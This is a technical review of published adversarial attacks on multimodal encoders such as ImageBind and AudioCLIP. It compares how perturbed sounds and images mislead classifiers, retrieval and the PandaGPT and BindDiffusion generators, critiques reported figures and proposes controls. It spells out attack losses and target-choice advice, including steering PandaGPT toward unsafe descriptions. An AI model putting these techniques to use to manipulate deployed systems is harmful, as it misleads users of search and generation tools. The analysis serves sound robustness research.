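There is less evidence on generation for sound than for images. Zhang and colleagues fed the embeddings of perturbed photographs to BindDiffusion, an image generator that accepts ImageBind vectors, and had a separate classifier label the results. The classifier ranked the target label first for 64% of the generated pictures and in the top five for 92%. For pictures generated from unaltered photographs, it ranked the true label first for only 42% and in the top five for 64%. That 42% is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that they evaluated only photographs from which BindDiffusion had generated a correctly classified picture.

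The perturbations changed ImageBind's embeddings of the photographs, but the same ordinary image classifier still gave 77% of the perturbed photographs their original labels and gave none of them the target label.

Akbarian and colleagues later repeated the measurement with the perturbed photographs that Zhang and colleagues had released, and got rates of 62% and 90%. Because the perturbations were the same, this confirms the scoring but not the whole attack. Akbarian and colleagues cut the rates to 0% and 2% by rebuilding each photograph with a generative model before passing it to ImageBind, and voting over ten versions, but they did not test sound.

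To test the attack on text generation, Zhang and colleagues perturbed thermal images to match the phrase "A criminal with a gun" in the embedding space, then asked PandaGPT what was in them. They used ImageBind's encoder for colour images because PandaGPT works poorly with ImageBind's thermal embeddings. They then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether each answer described anything unsafe. It flagged none of the answers for the unaltered images. For the perturbed images, it flagged 68% according to the paper's results table and the conference slides, but 64% according to the paper's text. An answer could count as unsafe without mentioning a criminal or a gun, so neither figure measures how often the attacker got the chosen content.

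Zhang and colleagues gave examples of generation from perturbed sound but reported no success rate. In one example, the similarity between a barking-dog clip and "a classical concert" rises in steps, and the generated pictures and text gradually change to match the concert. In another, perturbing a recording of a wolf howling changed its label from "white wolf" to "ram", and PandaGPT described the sound of a sheep bleating. PandaGPT had already mistaken the unaltered howl for a dog barking.

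These examples show that the attack can work on generators, but not how often. PandaGPT is poorly suited to measuring this because its developers fine-tuned it only on pairs of images and text. Zhang and colleagues note that it sometimes treats the embedding of a sound as if it came from a picture, so a reply that misses the target may reflect this error rather than a failure of the perturbation. Dou and colleagues later also scored pictures and text generated from perturbed sounds.

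### Rewording, many captions and a newer encoder

The rates near 100% are for attackers who know the exact text the application will use. A developer might write "the sound of rain" instead of "rain", and people who search for a clip choose their own words. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes in wording can defeat the attack. An image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that phrase but much lower in a search for "A walking elephant".

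They also found that the perturbed inputs stand out. In tests on LanguageBind, a newer encoder that ties each kind of input directly to text, four standard anomaly detectors ranked them on average within roughly the most suspicious 1%. The cause is the modality gap, the distance in the embedding space between texts and other inputs on the same subject. To match a text very closely, an image or clip has to leave the region where ordinary images or clips lie. If the attacker could place the embedding anywhere, the lowest possible average squared distance to the texts a user might choose would be

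( max{ ‖Δ‖ − √(β − σ_S), 0 } )² + σ_T

Here ‖Δ‖ is the size of the modality gap, σ_S and σ_T are the spreads of the ordinary inputs and the possible texts, and β is the largest average squared distance from ordinary inputs that the attacker will accept, since a larger distance risks detection. If the gap is 1 and β exceeds σ_S by 0.25, the attacker can cross half the gap, which leaves an average squared distance of 0.25 + σ_T from the possible texts. An attacker who accepts a larger β can remove the 0.25 but not σ_T, so more varied wordings make the best possible average match worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore aim at several texts at once while keeping the embedding near ordinary examples.

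An average of many captions can be an effective target. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, reversed the direction of the search by perturbing an item in the collection that users search with text. They scaled the embeddings of 100 random captions to length 1, averaged them, and moved an image towards the result with 1,000 PGD updates. A single such image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, compared with 102 for the unaltered image that ranked first most often. They also applied the method to AudioCaps clips, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. In their example, a clip of a barking dog comes up in searches for "Soothing jazz tunes" and "Funky disco beats". The attacker doesn't control which searches return the item, but doesn't need to guess their wording.

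Newer encoders remain vulnerable. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) reports that perturbations with a budget of 2/255 cut LanguageBind's accuracy from 74% to 9% on photographs and from 95% to 19% on everyday sounds. At 4/255, accuracy was 3% on photographs and 14% on sounds. Sound held up slightly better, as it did on ImageBind at small budgets, but the comparison favours sound because the sounds came from ESC-50, which has 50 classes, and the photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000. A photograph therefore has many more wrong labels close by. These figures also count any error as a success for the attacker, so they don't show how often LanguageBind would give a label the attacker had chosen.

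## Matching a clip to a chosen sound, and what generators then produce

An attacker can also make a clip match another sound instead of a text. In their CrossFire attack, Dou and colleagues used Stable Audio, a text-to-audio generator, to make a recording from the phrase "A tiger is barking", then perturbed the carrier clip until its embedding was close to the recording's. For photographs, they made the target image with Stable Diffusion from the phrase "A huge tiger". They tested CrossFire and Zhang and colleagues' direct attack, which targets the text's own embedding, on BindDiffusion, which generates pictures, and PandaGPT, which generates text. These tests come closest to directly comparing attacks on sound and images by what the generators produce.

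### A target on the same side of the gap

CrossFire scales both embeddings to length 1 and minimises the squared distance between them:

L(δ) = ‖ Ê(g) − Ê(x + δ) ‖² = 2 − 2 cos( E(g), E(x + δ) )

Here g is the generated sound, x is the carrier clip and Ê is the embedding after scaling. This loss is twice the one in the direct attack, with g in place of the text. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the doubling doesn't affect its updates. If both attacks use the same step size and number of updates, they differ only in their target.

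The choice of target matters because of the modality gap between texts and other inputs. Contrastive training can leave this gap open because it only requires a photograph to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. Dou and colleagues found that a real photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 (an angle of about 48 degrees) to their generated tiger picture and 0.29 (about 73 degrees) to the text "A huge tiger". This is a single photograph, but Zhang and colleagues also measured an average similarity of 0.29 between ImageNet photographs and their true labels on ImageBind.

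There is no such example for sound, but the figures for unaltered inputs give a rough idea. Unaltered ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.42 to the generated tiger picture and only 0.03 to the text. For AudioCaps clips, the averages were 0.19 to the generated sound and 0.17 to the text. CrossFire therefore starts much closer to its target than the direct attack does on photographs, but only slightly closer on sound. Yet at a budget of 0.01, it brought the AudioCaps clips to a similarity of 0.73, while the direct attack reached only 0.28. Perhaps a small perturbation can move a clip toward other sounds more easily than toward texts, but nobody has tested this.

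### Generators that learned from images

In *PandaGPT*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2023) connected ImageBind to Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. They froze ImageBind and trained one matrix that converts its embedding into an input for Vicuna, together with small additions to Vicuna's attention layers. They trained these parts on 160,000 conversations about images, so a sensible answer about a recording depends on ImageBind having placed sounds close enough to images in its embedding space. It often has, and in the published examples PandaGPT correctly describes a barking dog and a gunshot. Su and colleagues call it a research prototype that isn't ready for real-world use and list its reliance on a single vector per input as a limitation.

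This design suggests why CrossFire might do better than the direct attack. CrossFire pushes a photograph's embedding towards that of another picture, the kind of embedding PandaGPT learned from, while the direct attack pushes it towards text embeddings, which PandaGPT didn't learn from. The benefit should be smaller for sound, since PandaGPT didn't learn from sound embeddings either. The same would hold for BindDiffusion if it too learned mainly from image embeddings.

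### Success on pictures and text

Dou and colleagues drew 100 random files from each dataset and averaged the results of ten repeats. A generated picture counted as a success if OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, chose "A tiger" from ten labels, and a generated text counted if it contained the word "tiger". None of the unaltered files produced a success on either measure.

| Dataset and budget | Direct attack, pictures | Direct attack, text | CrossFire, pictures | CrossFire, text |
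|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 19% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 48% | 36% | 76% | 72% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 51% | 47% | 98% | 87% |
| ImageNet, 32/255 | 57% | 51% | 99% | 94% |
| AudioCaps, 0.005 | 12% | 7% | 27% | 19% |
| AudioCaps, 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 87% | 76% |
| AudioCaps, 0.05 | 76% | 51% | 94% | 86% |
| AudioCaps, 0.5 | 87% | 77% | 97% | 90% |
| AudioSet, 0.005 | 14% | 5% | 29% | 21% |
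| AudioSet, 0.01 | 17% | 47% | 84% | 65% |
| AudioSet, 0.05 | 72% | 51% | 90% | 82% |
| AudioSet, 0.5 | 84% | 74% | 94% | 87% |

CrossFire succeeded nearly as often on audio with a budget of 0.05 as on photographs with a budget of 16/255. For generated pictures, its success rate was 94% on AudioCaps and 90% on AudioSet, compared with 98% on ImageNet. For generated text, the rates were 86%, 82% and 87%. Rates on three other image collections were 96% or 97% for pictures and 84% to 89% for text. The audio and image budgets don't allow equally noticeable changes, so a difference of a few points means little.

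For sound, the choice of target mattered most at a budget of 0.01, which probably lets each spectrogram cell change by only 0.4 dB. At that budget, CrossFire produced a tiger picture from 87% of AudioCaps clips, compared with 19% for the direct attack. At large budgets, the choice mattered more for photographs, as expected from the account of the generators. In producing pictures, CrossFire led by 42 percentage points on ImageNet at 32/255 and by 10 points on each sound dataset at 0.5.

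Closeness to the target doesn't fully explain these results. On ImageNet, the direct attack reached a similarity of 0.93 to its text and produced tiger pictures 51% of the time. CrossFire reached a similarity of only 0.77 to its generated picture but produced tiger pictures 76% of the time. The differences were smaller on AudioCaps, where the direct attack succeeded 76% of the time with a similarity of 0.76 to its text, and CrossFire succeeded 87% of the time with a similarity of 0.73 to its generated sound.

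The direct attack also did much better on sound than on photographs, at 87% against 57% with the largest budgets. This is odd, because both kinds of input ended up very close to their target texts, at 0.94 and 0.96, and a generator should produce almost the same thing from almost the same vector. But the target texts differed. When the direct attack moved photographs towards "A huge tiger", PandaGPT's printed descriptions included large elephants, a large bear and large giraffes. The replies kept the size more reliably than the species, but only the species counted. The target text for sound, "A tiger is barking", has no size adjective. Dou and colleagues never used one phrase for both kinds of input, so the apparent advantage of sound may come from the wording.

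Their version of the direct attack may also be weaker than the original. Zhang and colleagues reported that a classifier ranked the target first for 64% of BindDiffusion's pictures. The classifier was presumably choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is harder than choosing from ten. The direct attack's 47% success on text for AudioSet at 0.01 also looks like a misprint, given its 17% on pictures.

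### One tiger, ten labels and a keyword

At a budget of 0.05, the perturbed AudioCaps clips had an average similarity of 0.97 to the generated sound. If all 100 clips shared one generated recording, the generators received nearly the same vector 100 times, and the success rate depends mostly on how strongly BindDiffusion and PandaGPT associate that recording with a tiger. The experiment is good evidence that the attack works on many carrier clips, but it tests only one target. The success rate might have been much higher or lower for other targets, such as rain or an accordion.

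The printed examples, all for photographs, suggest that one stand-in served for many files. For CrossFire's phrase "A huge tiger", every PandaGPT reply describes a cartoon tiger, and in nearly all of them it stands on its hind legs. The phrase mentions neither detail, so both probably came from the picture that Stable Diffusion drew. An attacker who uses CrossFire gets the intended noun plus whatever else the first generator added. The attacker could generate several stand-ins and keep the best, but the paper reports no test of this.

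"A tiger is barking" is a strange prompt for sound, since tigers roar and growl, and Stable Audio may well have generated something like a dog. Yet "A tiger" was the top label 94% of the time on AudioCaps, even though "A dog" was one of the ten labels. A simple control would have been to give the unperturbed recording to BindDiffusion and PandaGPT and count how often they produced a tiger. Dou and colleagues report no such figure, so it's unclear whether CrossFire's failures come from the perturbation or from a poor target.

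Success on pictures is easier than it sounds because the scorer has to choose one of ten labels: tiger, elephant, wolf, zebra, eagle, giraffe, kangaroo, dog, horse and groundhog. Even a picture of a car would receive one of them, and a blurred picture with orange stripes would probably count as a tiger because no other label fits it better. The scorer also isn't fully independent of the attacked model. Girdhar and colleagues took ImageBind's image and text encoders from OpenCLIP and kept them frozen, so the scorer may make some of the same mistakes as ImageBind.

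The keyword test is crude because it would count "I can't hear a tiger" as a success and "a large striped cat growling" as a failure. Its scores may also be unstable. Dou and colleagues found that leaving out the scaling to length 1 lowered success on text for AudioCaps from 86% to 81% at 0.05, and they concluded that the scaling matters. But ImageBind's public code already gives every sound embedding the same length, so leaving out the scaling should only multiply the loss by a constant and leave PGD's updates unchanged. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the text scores may vary by five points by chance.

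### The AudioCLIP figures

CrossFire's results on AudioCLIP, a very different encoder from ImageBind, would have made the case stronger, but the image figures are suspicious because they match ImageBind's at every budget. Only the success rates on text differed, and they were slightly lower on AudioCLIP than on ImageBind, at 73% versus 76% for a budget of 0.01 and 81% versus 86% for 0.05.

Dou and colleagues don't explain how AudioCLIP's embeddings reached the generators. PandaGPT's matrix was trained on ImageBind's embeddings. Both encoders output 1,024 numbers, so a program could probably accept AudioCLIP's embeddings in place of ImageBind's without an error, but the same direction means different things in the two spaces, so the output should be close to nonsense. Dou and colleagues could instead have computed the perturbations on AudioCLIP and then passed the clips through ImageBind.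 That would be a transfer attack, and a transfer attack that matched a white-box one at every budget would be remarkable.

The figures for the direct attack add to the doubt. With AudioCLIP on AudioCaps at a budget of 0.5, Zhang and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.49 to the target text. Dou and colleagues report 0.94 for the same encoder, dataset and budget, and also 0.94 for ImageBind. The simplest explanation is that many of the results in the AudioCLIP table are ImageBind results. If so, the evidence that CrossFire works on sound comes from one encoder.

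### Why another test found CrossFire weak

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who showed that rewording a target can defeat the direct attack, also tested CrossFire and found that it performed poorly. They perturbed images with a budget of 8/255 and 100 updates, using ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, another encoder for images, text and sound. They then checked whether each image matched wordings of the target that the attacker hadn't seen. CrossFire succeeded in 35% of classification attempts on average, and its images never ranked first in a search. The direct attack averaged 93% in classification and 46% in searches. MF-ii, an earlier attack that also aims at a generated image, scored 37% and 0%. The weakness therefore seems to come from that type of target rather than from a faulty reimplementation of CrossFire.

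The modality gap can explain the zero in searches. Suppose the generated tiger picture is 73 degrees from the text "A huge tiger", as the real photograph was. A perturbed photograph with a similarity of 0.97 to that picture is within about 14 degrees of it. The photograph must be at least 59 degrees from the text, so its similarity to the text can't exceed about 0.51. If it matched the picture's embedding exactly, the similarity would be 0.29, no better than that of an ordinary tiger photograph. A search collection contains real photographs that fit the user's words at least as well, and one of them will usually rank first. The direct attack can reach a similarity of 0.96 to its target text. Rewording the text lowers this somewhat, but the perturbed photograph often still ranks above every genuine one.

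Classification should be easier for CrossFire, because the tiger label only has to score higher than the other labels, as it usually does for a real tiger. The gap therefore doesn't fully explain an average of 35%. On ImageNet with ImageBind, CrossFire reached just 13%, although ImageBind labels about two-thirds of unaltered photographs correctly. The 13% is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of six points over three runs. The short search may partly explain the low results, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used 100 updates and Dou and colleagues used 3,000. The generated pictures may also have been poor examples of their classes.

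Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. A search or a classifier scores a perturbed input by how close its embedding is to those of texts. A generator uses the embedding directly, and seems to work best when that embedding resembles one from a natural input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested no generators, and Dou and colleagues did not check which label or caption the perturbed inputs received.

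Anomaly detection offers some independent support for this reading. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues screened out inputs with unusual embeddings, the direct attack's classification success fell from 93% to 20%, while CrossFire's fell only from 35% to 31%. The embeddings of CrossFire's images apparently stayed close to those of ordinary images, which are also what a generator would normally receive.

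An attacker who wants a false label or search result should therefore aim at the text, and one who wants a false picture or description should aim at something of the same kind as the carrier. The advice to aim at text is an extrapolation for sound, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues left CrossFire out of their tests on sounds after it did so badly on images. The small difference between 0.19 and 0.17 for unaltered AudioCaps clips is a reason for caution, since it could be a sign that the gap works differently for sound.

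### Targets with two elements

CrossFire loses much of its power when the target contains two things. Dou and colleagues tried "A dog is playing ball" on ImageNet photographs, with these results:

| Budget | Direct attack, pictures | Direct attack, text | CrossFire, pictures | CrossFire, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12% | 0% | 31% | 6% |
| 16/255 | 26% | 4% | 56% | 14% |
| 32/255 | 29% | 7% | 61% | 22% |

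At 16/255, success on pictures was 56%, compared with 98% for the tiger, and success on text was 14%, compared with 87%. The perturbation worked about as well as before, with a similarity of 0.96 to the generated picture. The second element must either have been lost later or never have been clear in the target's embedding.

Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. All ten labels now described dogs, including "A dog is playing frisbee" and "A dog is running", so a picture had to show the right activity as well as the right animal. A text reply had to contain both "dog" and "ball". Most of the printed replies to the direct attack mention a frisbee, which fails this rule but is close to what the attacker wanted. The printed replies to CrossFire all mention a dog with a ball, but they can't be typical, because at most 22% of its replies did so at any budget.

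Nobody has run this test on sound, where it matters a great deal because AudioCaps captions often list several sounds. To impose such a caption, CrossFire would need Stable Audio to generate every sound, ImageBind to represent them all in a single vector, and PandaGPT to recover them from that vector. The success rates for a single tiger are weak evidence that CrossFire could do this.

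## How AudioSet and AudioCaps affect the measured success

At a budget of 0.01, the direct attack made ImageBind choose the target label for 67 of 100 AudioSet clips, but the target caption for only 48 of 100 AudioCaps clips. The recordings are unlikely to explain the gap, because Kim and colleagues took every AudioCaps clip from AudioSet. The texts differ much more, since AudioSet has short category names and AudioCaps has whole sentences.

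### Where the labels and captions come from

Google built AudioSet because existing public datasets were too limited for research on everyday sounds, as Ellis explained in *Announcing AudioSet* (2017). Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues describe in *Audio Set* how they searched web text for phrases such as "sounds, such as X and Y", which gave them over 3,000 terms. They arranged the useful terms by hand into a hierarchy and merged categories that a typical listener couldn't tell apart. The hierarchy has 632 categories on up to six levels. For example, "Ambulance (siren)" comes under "Siren", which comes under "Emergency vehicle".

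For AudioSet, Google picked ten-second segments of YouTube videos that seemed likely to contain a given sound, and up to three people judged whether it was present. The raters watched the video as well as listening, because they found judging by sound alone far more difficult, so some labels may reflect what they saw. They were unanimous in 76% of votes, but agreement was very low for categories such as "Boiling" and "Bicycle". Google later asked experts to check ten random clips from most classes, found poor label accuracy in a substantial number of those classes, and began a second round of rating that covered at most 1,000 clips per class. Google lists 527 classes in the released dataset.

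An ImageNet photograph has one label from a list of 1,000. An AudioSet clip has 2.7 labels on average, and 56% of clips have the label "Music", so a random target is more likely to already describe the clip. A label drawn at random from the full dataset would be "Music" about a fifth of the time, so in roughly 12% of random pairings the target would be "Music" for a clip already labelled "Music". Such pairs probably added little to the 67% success rate, since ImageBind ranked the target first for only one of the 100 clips before any perturbation. Wrong labels make the model look worse on clean clips, but they matter less for the attack because its target is a random text whether or not the clip is labelled correctly.

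AudioCaps is closer to MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each have several captions written by people. A caption can describe multiple events and their order, as in Kim and colleagues' example "A drone is whirring followed by a crashing sound". AudioSet's labels could record the two sounds but not which came first.

### Overlap with the training data

AudioCLIP and ImageBind were both trained on AudioSet, but only AudioCLIP's training used the class names. Zhang and colleagues describe their test sets only as random subsets of 100, so some of the clips they attacked may have been in the encoders' training data.

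This overlap could make attacks harder, because training on a clip may tie its embedding more firmly to the right meaning. It could also make them easier, because the encoder may learn to place sounds very near certain texts, which would then be easier targets. AudioCLIP offers a rough check on the second possibility, because its training text included AudioSet's class names but not AudioCaps' captions. At a budget of 0.005, the attack reached the target label 93% of the time and the target caption 90% of the time, so having the exact target text in the training data seems to make little difference. Nobody has compared clips from inside and outside the training data with all else equal.

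### Which gaps are larger than chance

With only 100 clips, luck can move a success rate by several points. If p is the observed rate and n the number of clips, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

or 4.7 percentage points for 67 successes and 5.0 for 48. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. The Wilson interval, a version that behaves better for small samples and extreme rates, gives the range of 57% to 75% already mentioned for AudioSet, and 38% to 58% for AudioCaps.

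These two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference may still be real, since chance alone would produce it only if one sample came out too high and the other too low. The last column of the table gives an interval for the difference.

| Encoder and budget | AudioSet labels | AudioCaps captions | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, 0.005 | 13% | 1% | 12 (5 to 20) |
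| ImageBind, 0.01 | 67% | 48% | 19 (5 to 32) |
| ImageBind, 0.05 | 100% | 99% | 1 (−3 to 5) |
| AudioCLIP, 0.005 | 93% | 90% | 3 (−5 to 11) |
| AudioCLIP, 0.01 | 98% | 95% | 3 (−3 to 9) |

Only the first two gaps are distinguishable from chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as the one at 0.005 would appear about once in 800 tries, and a gap as large as the one at 0.01 about once in 150. The gap at 0.01 would be fairly weak evidence on its own, because Zhang and colleagues' results allow ten such comparisons (five budgets on two encoders). The top-five results at 0.01 differ in the same direction, with the target among the five nearest texts for 95% of AudioSet clips and 68% of AudioCaps clips.

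Captions are therefore harder targets than labels on ImageBind when the budget is small. AudioCLIP shows no clear sign of this, but its success rates are so close to 100% that a modest difference would be hard to see.

### Why a caption might be harder to hit

A sentence is a more specific target than a label, but in these tests the attacker knows the exact text, and each is encoded as a single vector. At the largest budget on ImageBind, clips came slightly closer to their target captions (0.96) than to their target labels (0.91), so the audio encoder can produce a vector close to that of a whole sentence. Specificity probably matters more for generators, which have to recover every sound in the caption from the vector.

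Another possible cause is the number of competing texts, since each additional one might be closer to the clip than the target is. AudioSet has at most 527 labels to search, while a caption search can include as many captions as the tester likes. Zhang and colleagues don't give the length of either list. With 527 labels, the target would be in the top five by chance for about one unaltered clip in 100. On ImageBind, it was in the top five for six in 100, so the list may have been shorter, or some targets may have been partly true of the clip.

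How close the competitors lie may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a perturbed clip has similarity s to its target, and a competing text has similarity ρ to that target. If the rest of the clip's embedding is unrelated to both texts, the clip's similarity to the competitor is sρ, so the target leads by

s(1 − ρ)

With s = 0.3, the lead over a competing text is 0.21 when ρ = 0.3 but only 0.03 when ρ = 0.9. AudioCaps may well contain many near-paraphrases, such as captions about a man talking while an engine runs. AudioSet's hierarchy also contains closely related labels, so a clip perturbed towards "Siren" could be classified as "Emergency vehicle". No one has published a measurement of how closely ImageBind's text embeddings cluster on either dataset.

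For an attack to succeed, the perturbed clip must also be closer to the target text than to its own text. On ImageBind, the average similarity between a clip and its own text before the attack is 0.21 for AudioCaps and 0.11 for AudioSet. This difference could explain why, at a budget of 0.01, AudioCaps clips came closer to their targets than AudioSet clips did (0.33 against 0.28), but the attack succeeded less often on them.

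ImageBind did worse on clean AudioCaps clips than on clean AudioSet clips, but it also resisted the attack better on AudioCaps. This complicates the idea that a model is easier to attack on material it handles badly. The gap between its 13% accuracy on clean AudioCaps clips and its 23% on clean AudioSet clips could be luck, but the top-five rates of 32% and 54% clearly differ. A crowded list of captions may explain both results, because it would make the true caption and the attacker's caption harder to rank first.

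### Aiming at the average of many wordings

All these figures are for attackers who know the application's exact wording. Because a perturbation fitted to one wording often fails on another, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Proxy Targeted Attack. The attacker knows the subject but not the words, and so collects sample texts, or proxies, that mention it. PGD then minimises

L(δ) = 1 − (1/N) Σ cos( E(x + δ), E(yⱼ) )

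where y₁ to y_N are the proxy texts. When all embeddings have length 1, this is the same as moving the clip's embedding towards the mean of the proxies. An optional second term helps the clip to avoid anomaly detection.

The argument for the method also explains why scattered wordings are harder to match. Let μ be the mean embedding of the wordings a user might choose. The scatter is V = 1 − ‖μ‖², which is 0 if the wordings share one embedding and grows as they spread out. An attacker who perfectly matches one random wording gets an average similarity of 1 − V to the others. Aligning the embedding with μ instead raises the average to √(1 − V), the highest possible.

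They measured a scatter of about 0.27 for class prompts on ImageBind, and 0.37 for captions in one of their measurements. Aiming at the mean would raise the average similarity from 0.73 to 0.85 for prompts and from 0.63 to 0.79 for captions, so captions would gain more but still end up lower. The calculation ignores the perturbation budget and the competing answers, so it doesn't predict a success rate.

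On images, the results broadly fit the argument. With a budget of 8/255, aiming at many wordings raised average success from 93% to 98% in classification and from 46% to 78% in searches. In searches of MS-COCO on ImageBind, success rose from 9% with one proxy text to 33% with five, 51% with ten and 67% with twenty. Choosing a better single text helped far less. The most central of 5,000 candidate captions gave 18%, compared with 14% for a random one and 49% for the proxy method in the same test.

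Both the number and the variety of proxies affected success. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept 50 proxies but cut each caption down to its keyword, the success rate in searches fell from about 55% to about 1%. Using proxies from a different dataset also lowered the success rate, from 56% to 44%. In classification, perturbations fitted to the standard prompt "a photo of a" succeeded 99.6% of the time on that prompt and 80.5% of the time on 80 varied templates.

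### The proxy attack on sound

To attack audio, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 and three datasets: AudioSet, AudioCaps and XmediaNet, which also includes images and texts. They don't say which encoder they used for the XmediaNet sounds. They conclude that perturbed audio is about as effective as perturbed images, and suggest that this is because sounds and images, unlike text, can be changed by tiny amounts. The table shows their audio results beside their closest image results.

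| Task | Input and encoder | Direct attack | Proxy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XmediaNet labels | Photographs, ImageBind | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| | Sounds, encoder not named | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet labels | Photographs, ImageBind | 77% | 94% |
| AudioSet labels | Sounds, ImageBind | 9% | 10% |
| | Sounds, AudioCLIP | 4% | 5% |
| XmediaNet searches | Photographs, ImageBind | 77% | 95% |
| | Sounds, encoder not named | 0.3% | 65% |
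| MS-COCO searches | Photographs, ImageBind | 20% | 71% |
| AudioCaps searches | Sounds, ImageBind | 0% | 66% |
| | Sounds, AudioCLIP | 6% | 23% |

The conclusion holds for XmediaNet's labels, where attacks with both sound and images succeed almost every time. It does not hold for AudioSet's labels, where the proxy attack succeeded in at most 10% of attempts, compared with 94% for ImageNet's. In XmediaNet searches on ImageBind, the proxy attack's success rate was 30 percentage points lower with sound than with photographs, and the direct attack almost never worked with sound.

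The AudioCaps result is the best support for the claim outside XmediaNet's labels. The printed percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so the test probably had 64 trials, and the 66% success rate would mean 42 successes. The 95% interval would then be 53% to 76%, which includes the 71% for MS-COCO. The comparison isn't exact, because the AudioCaps test used a clip to find a caption, while the MS-COCO test used a caption to find a photograph, and the two attack budgets don't allow equally noticeable changes.

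The AudioSet percentages are consistent with 2,400 trials, enough to make the low success rates reliable if the trials were independent. The proxy attack's AudioSet gains of 1.1 points on ImageBind and 0.3 on AudioCLIP could be due to chance, but its AudioCaps gains of 66 and 17 points are too large for that.

The AudioSet results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Class prompts scatter less than captions, so labels should be easier to reach than captions when the wording is unknown. But on ImageBind, the proxy attack reached 66% of AudioCaps captions and only 10% of AudioSet labels. The AudioSet results also conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, where the direct attack at the same budget reached the target label for 67% of AudioSet clips on ImageBind and 98% on AudioCLIP.

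Rewording can't easily explain a fall from 98% to 4%, since varied templates lowered the image attack's success by only about 19 points. The search was probably shorter, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues normally use 100 updates rather than 7,500. That may not explain much either, since 200 updates were enough to reach the target label every time on both encoders in one of Zhang and colleagues' image tests. AudioSet's overlapping labels might be responsible, or the two groups may have prepared the clips or scaled the budget differently. Until someone repeats the test, the 10% is a poor guide to how well sound attacks work in general.

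### Separating the explanations

Only the effect of wording has been tested by changing the texts while keeping the rest of the attack the same, and only on images. The AudioCaps results are consistent with that effect. The roles of crowded answer lists, clean accuracy and training overlap are inferred from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

In one comparison, Dou and colleagues held the target constant by using the same tiger sound and the same ten labels for both audio datasets. CrossFire's success on generated pictures never differed by more than four points between the datasets, although the gap for text reached 11 points at a budget of 0.01. This supports the view that the choice of carrier clips matters less than the choice of texts.

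Each AudioCaps clip also has AudioSet labels, which makes a better experiment possible. A researcher could attack each clip twice with the same budget, targeting a random label once and a random caption once, with both chosen from lists of equal length. Removing near-paraphrases from the caption list would then show how much of the 19-point gap comes from crowding among similar captions. Repeating the attacks on clips recorded after the encoders were trained would test the effect of overlap with the training data.

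## How the design of the audio encoder affects the attack

At a budget of 0.005, the direct attack on AudioSet labels succeeds 13% of the time on ImageBind and 93% of the time on AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset and loss for both, so the difference must come from the encoders or from what the budget limits. The attacker changes spectrogram cells for ImageBind and waveform samples for AudioCLIP, and the two inputs have different numbers of adjustable values. AudioCLIP also uses a different type of network, and its training linked sounds directly to text.

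### Two routes from sound to vector

ImageBind's audio encoder is a 12-layer transformer. It divides the spectrogram into squares that start every 10 cells, so a two-second clip yields 12 rows of 19 squares. Each layer compares every square with all the others, so a change at the start of a clip can affect how the network processes the end.

Girdhar and colleagues froze the image and text encoders and trained the audio encoder to give the sound of an AudioSet video an embedding close to those of frames from the same video. In a smaller version of the model, heavily distorting the frames during training cut accuracy on ESC-50 from 56.7% to 22.6%. The link from sound to text therefore depends heavily on the images that connect them.

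*SPANER* (2025) explains that AudioCLIP's sound encoder, ESResNeXt, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters over a time-frequency grid, so early layers respond to small patches of sound and later layers combine them. *PACS* (2022), a paper on physical reasoning from video and sound, gives the version as ESResNe(X)t-fbsp. The suffix refers to frequency B-splines, short wave shapes that the network uses to compute the grid from the waveform. Training can adjust these shapes, whereas an ordinary spectrogram uses fixed waves. AudioCLIP combines this encoder with a convolutional version of CLIP, and its training also changed CLIP's own encoders. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as merging the sound, image and text spaces.

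CLAP learns directly from sounds and written descriptions, without images. According to *Clip-TTS* (2025), its text encoder is either CLIP's or one based on the language models BERT or RoBERTa. *MAGIC-Enhanced Keyword Prompting for Zero-Shot Audio Captioning with CLIP Models* (2025) describes a later version for long recordings, which combines a shortened copy of the whole clip with separate segments. An attacker would probably have to manipulate both. CLAP would be a useful third case, but Zhang and colleagues chose two encoders that handle images, sounds and text together, and Dou and colleagues used the same ones.

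### What a budget of 0.005 allows

If the difference between samples and cells is the main cause, the gap should shrink once both budgets allow similar changes to the sound. At present they don't. Take a recording of barks with a faint background at a level of 0.002. Waveform noise at 0.005 multiplies the energy of that background by

1 + (0.005 / 0.002)² = 7.25

which is a rise of 8.6 dB. The same printed budget probably lets an attacker on ImageBind change a cell by only 0.2 dB. If AudioCLIP's network takes the logarithm of the energy, as sound encoders usually do, its attacker can change the quiet parts of the grid about 43 times as much. In the barks themselves, at a level of 0.5, the noise changes the sound by less than 0.1 dB, so there the attacker on ImageBind has more freedom. Most recordings have quiet moments or quiet frequency bands, however, and the attack can exploit them.

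AudioCLIP's success rates fit this account, because they are already near their maximum at a budget of 0.005 and rise by only a few points when the budget grows a hundredfold. The tests did not include budgets small enough for the attack's success rate to fall sharply. Much smaller budgets were possible, since a 16-bit file can store changes about 160 times smaller than 0.005.

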